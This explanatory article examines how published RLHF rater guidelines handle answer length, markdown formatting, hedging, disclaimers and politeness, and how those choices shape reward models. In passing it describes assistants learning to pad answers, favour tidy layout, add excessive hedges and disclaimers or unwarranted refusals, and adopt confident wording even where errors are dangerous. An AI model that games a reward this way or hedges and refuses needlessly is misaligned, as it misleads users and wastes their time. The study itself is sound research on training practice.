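# Rater guidance on response length, tone and formatting

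## Preference comparisons and the place of style in them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained to continue text. Its developers then train it further so that it answers questions in ways people find useful. Part of that training uses comparisons, in which a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters work from written guidelines on what makes a good answer. Some guidelines also cover how to treat long answers, bullet points, bold text, cautious wording or a polite tone, while others do not.

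Length, tone and formatting are features of an answer's style, as distinct from its content. They matter in preference comparisons because the assistant learns from the raters' choices and then writes for all users. If raters tend to prefer long answers, users may get them even when they want short ones.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before the comparisons began, a team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them.

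In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France and the model produces two answers. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B adds that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers B. Training uses the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, sometimes with a score for how strong the preference was, but usually not the rater's reason.

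Preference comparisons also show only which of two answers the rater preferred. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one merely less so.

OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six from four answers and 36 from nine. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model is meant to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

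The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. Its first use was in ranking competitors such as sports teams. In words: the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two scores and σ for the logistic function:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

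If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the formula assigns higher probability to the choices raters made, and it penalizes confident predictions of the wrong winner most heavily.

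In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts (about 31,000 for OpenAI), and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. No rater labels the answers at this stage. If the reward model gives points for the date and the Eiffel Tower, the assistant will tend to add similar details, even for a user who wanted one word. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which puts the assistant's own probabilities into the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the derivation.

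A single score therefore has to cover everything raters care about. Lambert lists tone, format and length among the things it combines, along with helpfulness and honesty. There is little data for separating them. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking in which each model had more than 26,000 comparisons on average. An answer in a training set is typically compared with one other answer, once. The reward model has to estimate the answer's worth from features it shares with other answers, and length is probably among the easiest of these to pick up.

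### What a guideline contains, and where style comes in

Developers and the companies that supply raters agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases and that outsiders normally don't see. These documents usually contain a definition of a good answer, a list of criteria, an order of priority among them, worked examples and a rule for ties. In its template *Example RLHF guidelines*, the data vendor Mercor asks raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain any trade-offs.

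Some research teams deliberately let raters decide which criteria matter most. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a guideline with four criteria and no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade them off. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had even less guidance and picked the answer they would prefer to receive.

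Style can be one of the criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers legal scoring lists that award points for structure and style as well as substance. The points determine how much each counts relative to the others. If a guideline lists style as a criterion without giving weights, each rater has to decide how much a clear layout makes up for leaving out an exception.

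A guideline can also use style only as a tie-break. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) puts correctness first and counts length, fluency, politeness and formatting only between answers that are otherwise tied. This works as intended if raters can tell when two answers are equally correct. The raters in that study had a reference answer. Someone comparing two pieces of travel advice has none and may mistake the better-looking answer for the more accurate one, in which case style decides the comparison without the rater ever applying the tie-break.

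Another option is to rate tone on a separate scale. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record whether an answer used language appropriate for a customer assistant, separately from its overall quality. This lets developers study tone by itself, but tone may still affect the overall rating. Research on marking has long found halo effects, where a general impression of a piece of work influences the marks for individual criteria. A judgement on one criterion, such as tone, could well influence the general impression too.

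Finally, some guidelines exclude style from the judgement, and others have no rule on it. The guideline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tells raters not to let headings, bullet lists or bold markers influence them. The raters read the raw markup in a spreadsheet, so bold text didn't appear bold. Mercor's template has no rule on length or formatting, so raters are free to apply personal taste, which a ban would require them to notice and set aside.

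The tie rule determines how raters can record close calls. The guideline for research reports forbids ties and relies on a majority vote among at least three raters, while other guidelines offer "about the same" as an option. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two answers are closer in quality, which seems right. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on the choices that raters had marked "much better". A rater forced to choose between near-equal answers may go by length and layout, which are visible at a glance. Close calls are therefore a good place to look for any effect of guideline wording about style.

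### Why length is hard to judge

Longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of an answer into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the rater, the same answer pasted three times over lost to the original more often than it won, and so did an answer padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers written to be detailed, however, beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones.

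So that AI rater did not reward length in itself. But the amount of information in a text is a statistical quantity that doesn't measure its usefulness to the user. An answer can score high on it and still make the fact the user asked for hard to find.

Quality and length are just as hard to separate when the raters are human experts. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually much longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to be longer instead and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. If being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance was associated with length.

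Yang and colleagues reasonably decline to call this a bias, since legal quality often lies in edge cases and careful reasoning, which take up space. The figure is consistent with lawyers rewarding either thoroughness or length alone. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, which is short for legal work, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. Lambert similarly explains that this kind of training makes assistants wordier because long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

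Some direct evidence supports that feeling. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

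*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had less bleak results. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right, but lowered it when the model was wrong. Participants in both studies judged or used single answers rather than choosing between two, but a rater who can't check the facts is in much the same position.

### Justified preference and length bias

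The pair about Paris shows how a justified preference for a longer answer differs from length bias, which is a preference for longer answers beyond what their extra content is worth to the user. If the user is filling in a form, everything after "Paris" is useless, and the date is one more claim that somebody would have to check. A rater who picks B for this user because it looks like more work went into it shows length bias. If the user is a pupil preparing a short talk on France, B is the better answer, partly because of its length, and a rater who picks it with the pupil in mind has a justified preference. The record of the comparison is the same in both cases.

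A perfectly even split between long and short answers is therefore the wrong goal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes this point explicitly about reward models. It tests whether wordiness alone leads a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one, using school mathematics because a correct answer there can be short or long. This isolates the effect of wordiness, but it requires questions with an answer key.

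For open questions, researchers build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one style feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it again without the feature, so that both versions carry the marks of rewriting. The two versions can still differ in content. In one example, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which a rater might reasonably want to know.

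Lists raise the same problem. Another example from Bharadwaj and colleagues gives three benefits of exercise once in a sentence and once as numbered points. The numbered version is better for someone who wants to tick them off. But if the answer were an argument in which each step depends on the one before, splitting it into points could remove the connections, and a rater who still preferred the list would be rewarding tidiness. In existing comparisons where only one answer was structured, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose it 65.5% of the time, a figure that doesn't separate choices made because the structure was useful from choices made because it looked tidy.

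A hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain, is justified when the claim is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues compared "I am not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust in the answers corresponded more closely to whether the answers were correct. A rater who marks down a justified hedge because the confident answer reads better is wrongly judging by style. A rater who rewards caution about a plain fact makes the same mistake, and Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

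### Two separate questions

To test whether a guideline's wording changes which answers raters choose, one would give comparable raters the same pairs of answers under different instructions. A rule against padding may have no effect if raters can't recognise padding or would have rejected it anyway.

Even if guidance changes raters' choices, the change may not reach the reward model. Training commonly reduces a graded preference to a plain win or loss, and developers may mix human comparisons with judgements by AI raters, in proportions that Lambert says are unknown for the latest models. A small shift in one batch of data could therefore disappear. A reward model that favours long answers also does not show that a guideline asked for them, since raters' habits or the AI-made part of the data could produce the same result. Lambert says that the whole chain from instructions to data to behaviour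 remains largely unaudited for commercial assistants.

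## What published guidelines say about length and formatting

Published rater guidelines range from a short sheet with no rule on length or formatting to a long NVIDIA document with a five-point scale for length and rules on how much weight raters should give readable formatting. Most come from research papers or open datasets.

Guidelines can address length in several ways. They can ask raters to favour concise answers, score length on its own scale, count padding as a fault under another criterion, or use length only to break ties. They can also show raters scored examples, or leave length out and let raters judge how long an answer should be. Many guidelines combine several of these approaches, and the combinations don't always favour the same length.

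### General exhortations

In 2020, OpenAI hired raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Its instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness ("short and to-the-point") and style, which meant that the summary should read like the original post. OpenAI told raters that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading off these qualities, and that they would learn to do so through practice and feedback.

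The low rank of conciseness probably mattered less than it would for a chatbot. Summaries are short, and OpenAI trained its starting model on examples of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so raters seldom had to compare responses of very different lengths. Even so, the trained models tended to write close to the top of the allowed range.

OpenAI treated length as part of helpfulness for InstructGPT, which took open-ended requests. In the instructions for the final evaluation, the fifth of six examples of helpful behaviour is "Not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question." There is no corresponding line on markdown, the plain-text markup that uses asterisks for bold type and hyphens for bullet points.

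The weight of the line on rambling depends on the priority given to helpfulness, which OpenAI changed between stages. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The training instructions changed during the project, but if they already included this line, it carried more weight in labelling than in the final evaluation.

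A general instruction about length is easy to write and adapts to the task, since 300 words may be rambling for a question about a capital city and brief for one about tax. But it sets no threshold, and the same document can easily contain an opposite instruction. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for companies that commission such work, includes a sample table of dos and don'ts for people who write model answers. The table contrasts "Provide detailed, thoughtful responses" with "Give short, unhelpful answers" and omits short, helpful answers. A sample rubric later in the guide counts an overly verbose answer as a major error. A contributor who remembers the table will probably write longer answers than one who remembers the rubric.

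Mercor's sample style guide also gives a good and a bad answer about photosynthesis. The good answer is a three-sentence paragraph. The bad one replies to the prompt "photosynthesis?" with "it's how plants make food from sunlight." It's fair to criticize the missing capital letter, but many people who typed that prompt would be happy with the answer. Mercor itself warns that models pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce when they rank answers.

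### Leaving length to the rater

Other guidelines have no rule on length. One is *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, which Lambert (2023) wrote for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Raters use a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two chatbot answers they prefer. The sheet defines helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". It is partly based on OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, but it omits their line against rambling and doesn't mention markdown.

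Lambert asks raters to look for complete answers, "with no hanging or incomplete words". Answers that reach a length limit are the most likely to break off, so this check probably leads raters to reject some long answers they would otherwise prefer. By contrast, raters in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) accept an answer that breaks off at the 512-token limit, as long as the part they can read is valid and on topic.

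*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) makes the best-developed case for giving raters little instruction. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible answers at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but largely let them define helpfulness by their own intuitions. The researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller set of carefully checked comparisons.

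This argument applies well to length. It would be very hard to write down how long a good answer to an arbitrary question should be, but most people notice when an answer to their own question is too long. These crowdworkers were judging answers to questions they had written. The case for intuition is weaker when raters read a stranger's prompt, because they have to guess what the stranger wanted.

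Anthropic's approach made its ratings less consistent. Its crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's summary raters, who had written criteria, paid training and regular feedback, agreed with researchers on an estimated 73%, although summaries may be easier to compare. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work but made the answers look well supported.

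A developer that leaves out the rules can still influence raters' taste. Anthropic chose which crowdworkers to keep mainly by the sophistication and variety of their own dialogues. At the point of selection, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If most of them liked long answers, the reward model would learn to score long answers higher. Anthropic excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker had chosen the weakest level of preference, which should have removed some of the close calls in which length might have affected the choice.

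Prompts can matter as much as ranking rules. Mercor's sample ranking guidelines have no rule on length, but Mercor asks raters who write their own prompts to "encourage detailed responses" and to avoid yes-or-no questions. A dataset built this way contains few questions best answered in one word, so it has few examples from which a reward model could learn that a short answer is sometimes better.

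### Markdown and layout

Guidelines that have rules on formatting usually favour it. Open Assistant was a volunteer project, run by the non-profit LAION, to build an open dataset of chatbot conversations. In its *Guidelines*, LAION asks people who write answers to break up longer replies with paragraphs and to "Make use of Markdown syntax to better format lists, tables or blocks of code". It asks people who rank answers to penalize those that are hard to read because they lack formatting. Rankers should also consider how well replies follow the guidelines in general, so the advice on markdown is also a ranking criterion.

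LAION says raters must not rank replies by length and should look for the one that best answers the query. But they should penalize a reply if superfluous details obscure the requested information and "make up a large part of the message". These rules are consistent if raters penalize length only for the harm it does to the reader. The instructions for writers are harder to reconcile, because LAION asks them both to be concise and to add details that expand on the request.

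*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, goes further by including in its helpfulness criteria the rule that "A highly structured and detailed response should receive a relatively high helpfulness score", even if the answer raises ethical concerns. The helpfulness score excludes safety, so the rule reasonably keeps raters from using it to mark down a useful but risky answer. But as worded, the rule rewards structure and detail whether or not the user needs them.

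The main argument for rewarding formatting is that people read answers on a screen, where prices are easier to use in a table than in a paragraph. But a tidy layout can also make weak content look stronger. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* bans judging by layout, which guards against this but also keeps raters from rewarding a useful table.

OpenAI made a more limited adjustment in 2020, when it asked raters who scored news summaries to put less emphasis on flowing sentences. Its reference summaries had started out as bullet points, so raters might otherwise have marked down a summary for a feature of the source data.

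*Spectrum Tuning* asks raters to mark each answer as valid or invalid rather than choose between two answers. Length and format count only when the prompt specifies them. If a prompt asks for "a few sentences", for example, a one-word answer is invalid. This rule is easy to apply and hard to abuse, but it gives raters no guidance when the user didn't mention length or format.

### A separate scale for length

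NVIDIA has published a series of datasets called HelpSteer, along with the guidelines its raters used. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concern that a reward model trained only on preferences may learn to favor longer answers even when they are no better. Raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores for helpfulness and verbosity make it possible to distinguish long answers that are helpful from those that are useless.

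The scale describes length without judging it. An answer can get the top score for verbosity because it repeats itself or because it is full of "rich and insightful detail". The version in the 2025 guidelines runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Label | Description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succinct | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond what the prompt requests |
| 2 | Pretty short | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
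| 3 | Intermediate length | Adequate for a full answer, neither wordy nor concise |
| 4 | Moderately long | On the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
| 5 | Verbose | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt requested |

All versions of the scale are relative to the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. In the guidelines' example, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. Later versions add that a very long list normally counts as verbose even if each item is short.

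A separate verbosity scale is useful because developers can decide afterwards how to use the score. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict all five scores, then searched for the combination that did best on a benchmark. They ended up giving verbosity a negative weight, which they could not have done with a single preference label.

Scoring length separately takes more work, and raters find it hard to do consistently. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, HelpSteer2's raters at first reached 0.34 for verbosity and 0.47 for helpfulness. NVIDIA and its contractor then clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, added reviews and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Agreement rose to 0.54 for verbosity and 0.71 for helpfulness. Because these changes happened at the same time, the figures don't show how much the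 clearer guidelines contributed.

Researchers outside NVIDIA have also used the scale. *AMoPO* (2025) uses GPT-4o as a rater, with a prompt whose level descriptions closely follow HelpSteer's. The prompt includes an instruction to explain how the answer could improve, although neither end of a neutral length scale is better.

### Worked examples

Scored examples can settle questions that definitions leave open, such as whether a short answer is necessarily a good one. In one HelpSteer example, the prompt contains a passage on blue light and a request to summarize it in two sentences. An answer that only copies the opening sentence scores 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness. Two proper summaries each score 2 for verbosity and 4, the maximum, for helpfulness.

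An example in HelpSteer2 is more directly relevant to padding. The prompt is a paragraph about a pop song and a question about whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3 and 2. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence, so the longer answer seems to have scored lower on helpfulness either because of its length or because it doesn't contain the word the user asked for.

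The guidelines don't specify whether the problem was the length or the missing "No". A rater who thinks it was the length will mark down full sentences in general, while one who thinks it was the missing "No" will do so only if the user asked for a yes or a no. In another example, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the answer runs to 19 items before breaking off mid-word. It gets the maximum score for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness, the same helpfulness score as the full sentence about the song. Examples are probably the best way to convey a standard for length, but raters need enough of them to see which feature affected the score.

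### Length and layout in the HelpSteer3-Preference rules

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added detailed rules for turning such scores into a choice between two answers. Three to five raters score both answers on the five axes. They then mark one as slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. They cannot mark a tie. The guidelines give priority to helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, verbosity and complexity.

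Verbosity should normally have "no direct impact" on a rater's choice between answers, because both short and long answers can be good. Raters instead account for the effects of length under other criteria. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and an answer so short that it omits something important loses points for correctness. This helps because raters have to identify what is wrong with a long answer, and an answer loses nothing for its length if everything in it is relevant.

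But correctness comes before clarity in the order of priority, so a rater who follows it will treat a missing detail as a worse fault than a superfluous one. In HelpSteer2, irrelevant information was listed under correctness, and raters scored answers without ranking them. Moving it to clarity made padding a lesser fault than omission, which gives writers and models some reason to include too much rather than too little.

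#### The rule for ties

Using length only as a tie-break is attractive because it gives raters a rule for choosing between otherwise equal answers and doesn't affect other comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference has two versions of this rule. In the passage on criteria, a preference based on length is "acceptable" if the answers are otherwise tied, which would also allow a rater to pick the longer one. In the firmer passage on strength of preference, raters "should slightly prefer the shorter one".

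The difference in wording could decide whether the rule affects the reward model. Wang and colleagues average the three ratings that agree most and round to the nearest whole number. "Slightly better" counts as one point for the preferred answer. If all three raters slightly prefer the shorter answer, the pair goes into training. If one of them slightly prefers the longer answer, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and pairs with a zero are excluded from reward model training. So when two answers really are tied, the rule affects training only if all three raters apply it.

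#### How much formatting counts

When judging clarity, raters should generally prefer answers whose formatting makes them easier to read, such as through "appropriate use of paragraphs, lists, tables" in markdown. If a user asks for a table and gets a bullet list, the answer fails to follow instructions, which counts against correctness rather than clarity.

Formatting can also determine how strong a preference is. An answer is rated slightly better for minor differences, and better if both answers are correct but it is significantly better formatted. "Major differences in readability and formatting" make it much better, the same rating as when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A rater could defend this for a page of code without line breaks, but applying it to bullet points would treat layout as being as important as the facts.

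#### Where the rules conflict

Helpfulness comes first and determines the strength of preference, but it is an overall rating that covers "all other axes above", including verbosity. To get full marks, an answer must be "to the point without any unnecessary information". Length therefore affects the ranking only indirectly, though the effect could be large. An unnecessary paragraph can lower an answer's scores for both clarity and helpfulness.

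A similar problem affects formatting. Suppose a rater gives two answers a 4 for helpfulness, but one is much easier to read. The formatting rule calls for rating that one "better", but "better" requires a helpfulness gap of one or two points, and equal scores allow only "slightly better". The rater can obey both rules only by changing a helpfulness score, so a difference in layout ends up in the data as a difference in overall quality.

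The hardest conflict to resolve is over explanations that nobody asked for. The clarity rule favours answers with "relevant additional explanations", but the description of a perfectly helpful answer excludes unnecessary information. An explanation of why a medicine should be taken with food may be relevant or unnecessary, depending on the reader. The tie-break for the shorter answer doesn't resolve this, because it applies only once the rater has decided that the explanation made no difference.

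Programmers who rated code were also told to check whether it contained enough comments, so for them more text could well mean a better answer. Wang and colleagues also wrote a condensed version of the rules for an AI rater that they trained on the human ratings. Under these rules, the AI rater judges whether an answer provides "enough detail without being too verbose" and must rank answers strictly, even when their scores are equal. The condensed version omits the tie-break and the preference for readable markdown, so the AI rater could learn about them only from the human ratings.

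### One yes-or-no question under four guidelines

Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year. One assistant replies "No. February 2100 will have 28 days." The other gives this 120-word answer:

No, 2100 is not a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. This exception rules out 2100, as it did 1900, but not 2000. The leap years on either side of 2100 are 2096 and 2104, so anyone born on 29 February will have no birthday on that date between those years.

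Everything in both answers is true, so the choice depends on what a rater makes of the extra hundred words and the layout.

| Guideline | What bears on the choice | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT | Helpful answers are not overly long and don't repeat the question | Short answer |
| Lambert's sheet for Hugging Face | The rater's personal sense of what is useful | Depends on the rater |
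| LAION's guidelines for Open Assistant | Related details are welcome unless they obscure the answer | Long answer, narrowly |
| Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference | A perfectly helpful answer has no unnecessary information | Short answer, narrowly |

OpenAI's instructions give the clearest result. They favor the short answer, because the long one starts by repeating the question and then covers other years, which the user didn't ask about. Under Lambert's sheet, a rater in a hurry will choose the short answer and one who likes to know the reason will choose the long one, and both will have followed the instructions.

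LAION's raters can't choose the short answer just because it is short. Extra details make up most of the long answer, but the bold first line keeps them from obscuring the "no", so the penalty for superfluous detail doesn't clearly apply. The rest of the long answer is relevant to the request and uses markdown much as LAION recommends. A rater who gives more weight to the advice to be concise could still reasonably choose the short answer.

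HelpSteer3-Preference requires the most steps to compare the two answers. The long answer gets 5 for verbosity and the short one 1 or 2, but these scores don't directly affect the verdict. Both answers are fully correct. The long answer loses a point for clarity because its list of other years is probably irrelevant, and a point for helpfulness because the information is unnecessary. The short answer therefore scores 5 for helpfulness and the long one 4, and a one-point gap allows the short answer to be rated either "slightly better" or "better".

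But a rater who thinks the leap-year rules are part of a good answer may give both answers 5 for helpfulness. The answers also tie on correctness, so the rater moves to the next criterion, clarity, which rewards relevant explanations and readable formatting. The long answer ranks higher on clarity, so the rater does not use the tie-break for the shorter one.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the user had added "answer only yes or no". The long answer would then break an explicit instruction, which would count heavily against it under HelpSteer3-Preference and make it invalid under *Spectrum Tuning*. LAION's raters, who look for the reply that best satisfies the request, would also have a good reason to prefer the short answer. But users often don't give such instructions. Of the prompts OpenAI labelled in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model, only about a quarter contained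 any explicit constraint other than a safety constraint.

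## What guidelines say about hedging, disclaimers and politeness

Hedges and disclaimers make an answer longer, so raters can penalize them under a rule against padding. But a hedge also changes what an answer claims. A rater who treats "may" as padding in "this mushroom may be poisonous" will sometimes prefer "this mushroom is poisonous" when that is false. Guidelines for raters therefore tend to cover uncertainty under truthfulness or correctness. They contain much less about apologies, warnings and warmth, which developers discuss more fully in public documents on how an assistant should behave.

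### False premises and real uncertainty

OpenAI's instructions to the human raters in the final evaluation of InstructGPT include an example in which a hedge is a fault. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise, because she never did, rather than say "It's not totally clear". That wording implies that she went to jail and that only the reason is in doubt. OpenAI put the example under truthfulness, which outranked helpfulness for most tasks at that stage.

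Raters could reverse that order if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in "high stakes" areas such as therapy or medical and legal advice. They could prefer a useful answer about baking bread despite a small overstatement, but if the overstatement was about a drug, they should prefer a more carefully worded answer.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Most people want such an assistant to be polite and get on with the task, so this question counts against rudeness and lectures. It is less useful for judging apologies and friendly small talk, which some customers find considerate and others tiresome.

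OpenAI also influenced tone through its choice of raters. Applicants had to pick out sensitive passages, which included judgemental text as well as violent or political text. OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' and used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff, so applicants who didn't notice a judgemental tone were less likely to get the job.

Wang and colleagues give a broader rule in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, which are also for human raters. When a prompt has a false premise, is ambiguous or has no definitive answer, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses that problem. The rule is part of correctness, which takes priority over clarity and length, so an answer with a caveat about a real uncertainty should beat a neater one without it.

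Raters can tick a box to mark that a response fails to address a mistake or ambiguity in the prompt, but only if the omission makes the answer confusing or misleading. An answer that follows the natural reading of the prompt needs no caveat. For example, an answer to "What time does the sun go down?" doesn't need to explain that the Earth is moving rather than the sun.

A useful hedge can be very short. Spain won the men's European football championship for the fourth time in July 2024. Under the guidelines, an answer that lists only the three earlier wins loses points for correctness unless it begins with "As of July 2021". A model can also decline a question without penalty if it correctly explains that its knowledge is out of date, but unwarranted refusals count against correctness.

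None of the five rating scales covers warmth, politeness or apology, though raters can consider them in the overall helpfulness score. The bigger gap is that raters flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Disclaimers are probably most common on these topics, so a reward model trained on this dataset has to learn their value from other kinds of questions.

### Rules against preachy answers

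Contractors on projects for Google and Meta had more direct instructions on tone. Business Insider's *How Big Tech is cracking down on 'preachy' AI* (2025) describes leaked training documents with rules for flagging chatbot answers that seemed judgmental or preachy. Freelancers for Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier, two platforms that supply such workers, had to spot and remove any hint of a lecturing or nudging tone. They sometimes rewrote the answers.

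Rewriting answers probably gives a developer more control over tone than ranking them does, because a rewritten answer gives the model acceptable wording to imitate, while a low rank shows only that something was wrong.

"Any hint" is a strict standard, and a response can nudge through its content as well as its tone. If a user mentions having had four drinks and asks for the quickest route home by car, an answer that suggests a taxi is nudging them, but that suggestion is also the most useful part of the answer. A rater can fairly remove a paragraph moralizing about drink-driving, but applying the rule literally would mean removing the taxi suggestion as well.

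According to Business Insider, the companies hoped friendlier chatbots would increase engagement and stop users from feeling lectured. Users benefit from fewer lectures, but engagement mainly benefits the company. The two aims conflict when a user needs an unwelcome warning.

### OpenAI's Model Spec before the 2026 revision

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to explore how far models could learn from the text directly.

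Later guidelines were addressed more to the model. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* begins with an overview mainly for human readers, and the rest is instructions to the model. It therefore shows what OpenAI wanted from its assistant, but raters may have worked from different or shorter instructions.

#### Hedges and disclaimers

The 2025 version tells the model to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers, apologies and reminders that it is an AI. Examples of remarks to avoid include "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" and a warning that writing efficient code for graphics chips takes a lot of study. One apology per context is enough. OpenAI explains that such remarks make conversations less efficient and that users may find them condescending.

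Under a separate guideline, the model should express uncertainty when doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It should hedge more when it is less sure and when a mistake would do more damage. It should normally use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" rather than percentages. It should leave out doubtful details that aren't essential, which avoids both the hedge and the possible mistake.

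Some hedges fail because they contain no information. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI accepts an answer that gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. It rejects an answer that leaves out those reasons and only calls the matter hard to judge and speculative.

Whether a hedge is right can also depend on whether the model has memorized the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the word. This hash appears so often on the web that the model can memorize it, so putting "If I remember correctly" before the right hash counts as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should express uncertainty and recommend a tool. A rater can check either hash in seconds but can't tell whether the model remembered it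 or guessed.

OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Leaving out the hedge gains the user an amount a if the answer is right and costs an amount b if it is wrong. Confident wording is then better on average when

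p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b)

If a confident wrong answer does as much harm as a confident right answer does good, the model should sound confident whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should sound confident only when it is more than 90% sure. OpenAI's advice to be more careful when the stakes are high corresponds to assuming that a confident wrong answer does more harm.

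Preference comparisons can lose this information. Suppose raters know the correct answers and follow OpenAI's order, and the model is right 70% of the time. The confident version of each answer will beat the hedged version in 70% of comparisons. If developers record only wins and losses, and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it will learn to score confident wording higher, even on questions where a mistake would be dangerous. Recording how strongly raters prefer one answer would help, but only if they marked dangerous mistakes as far worse and training used the difference.

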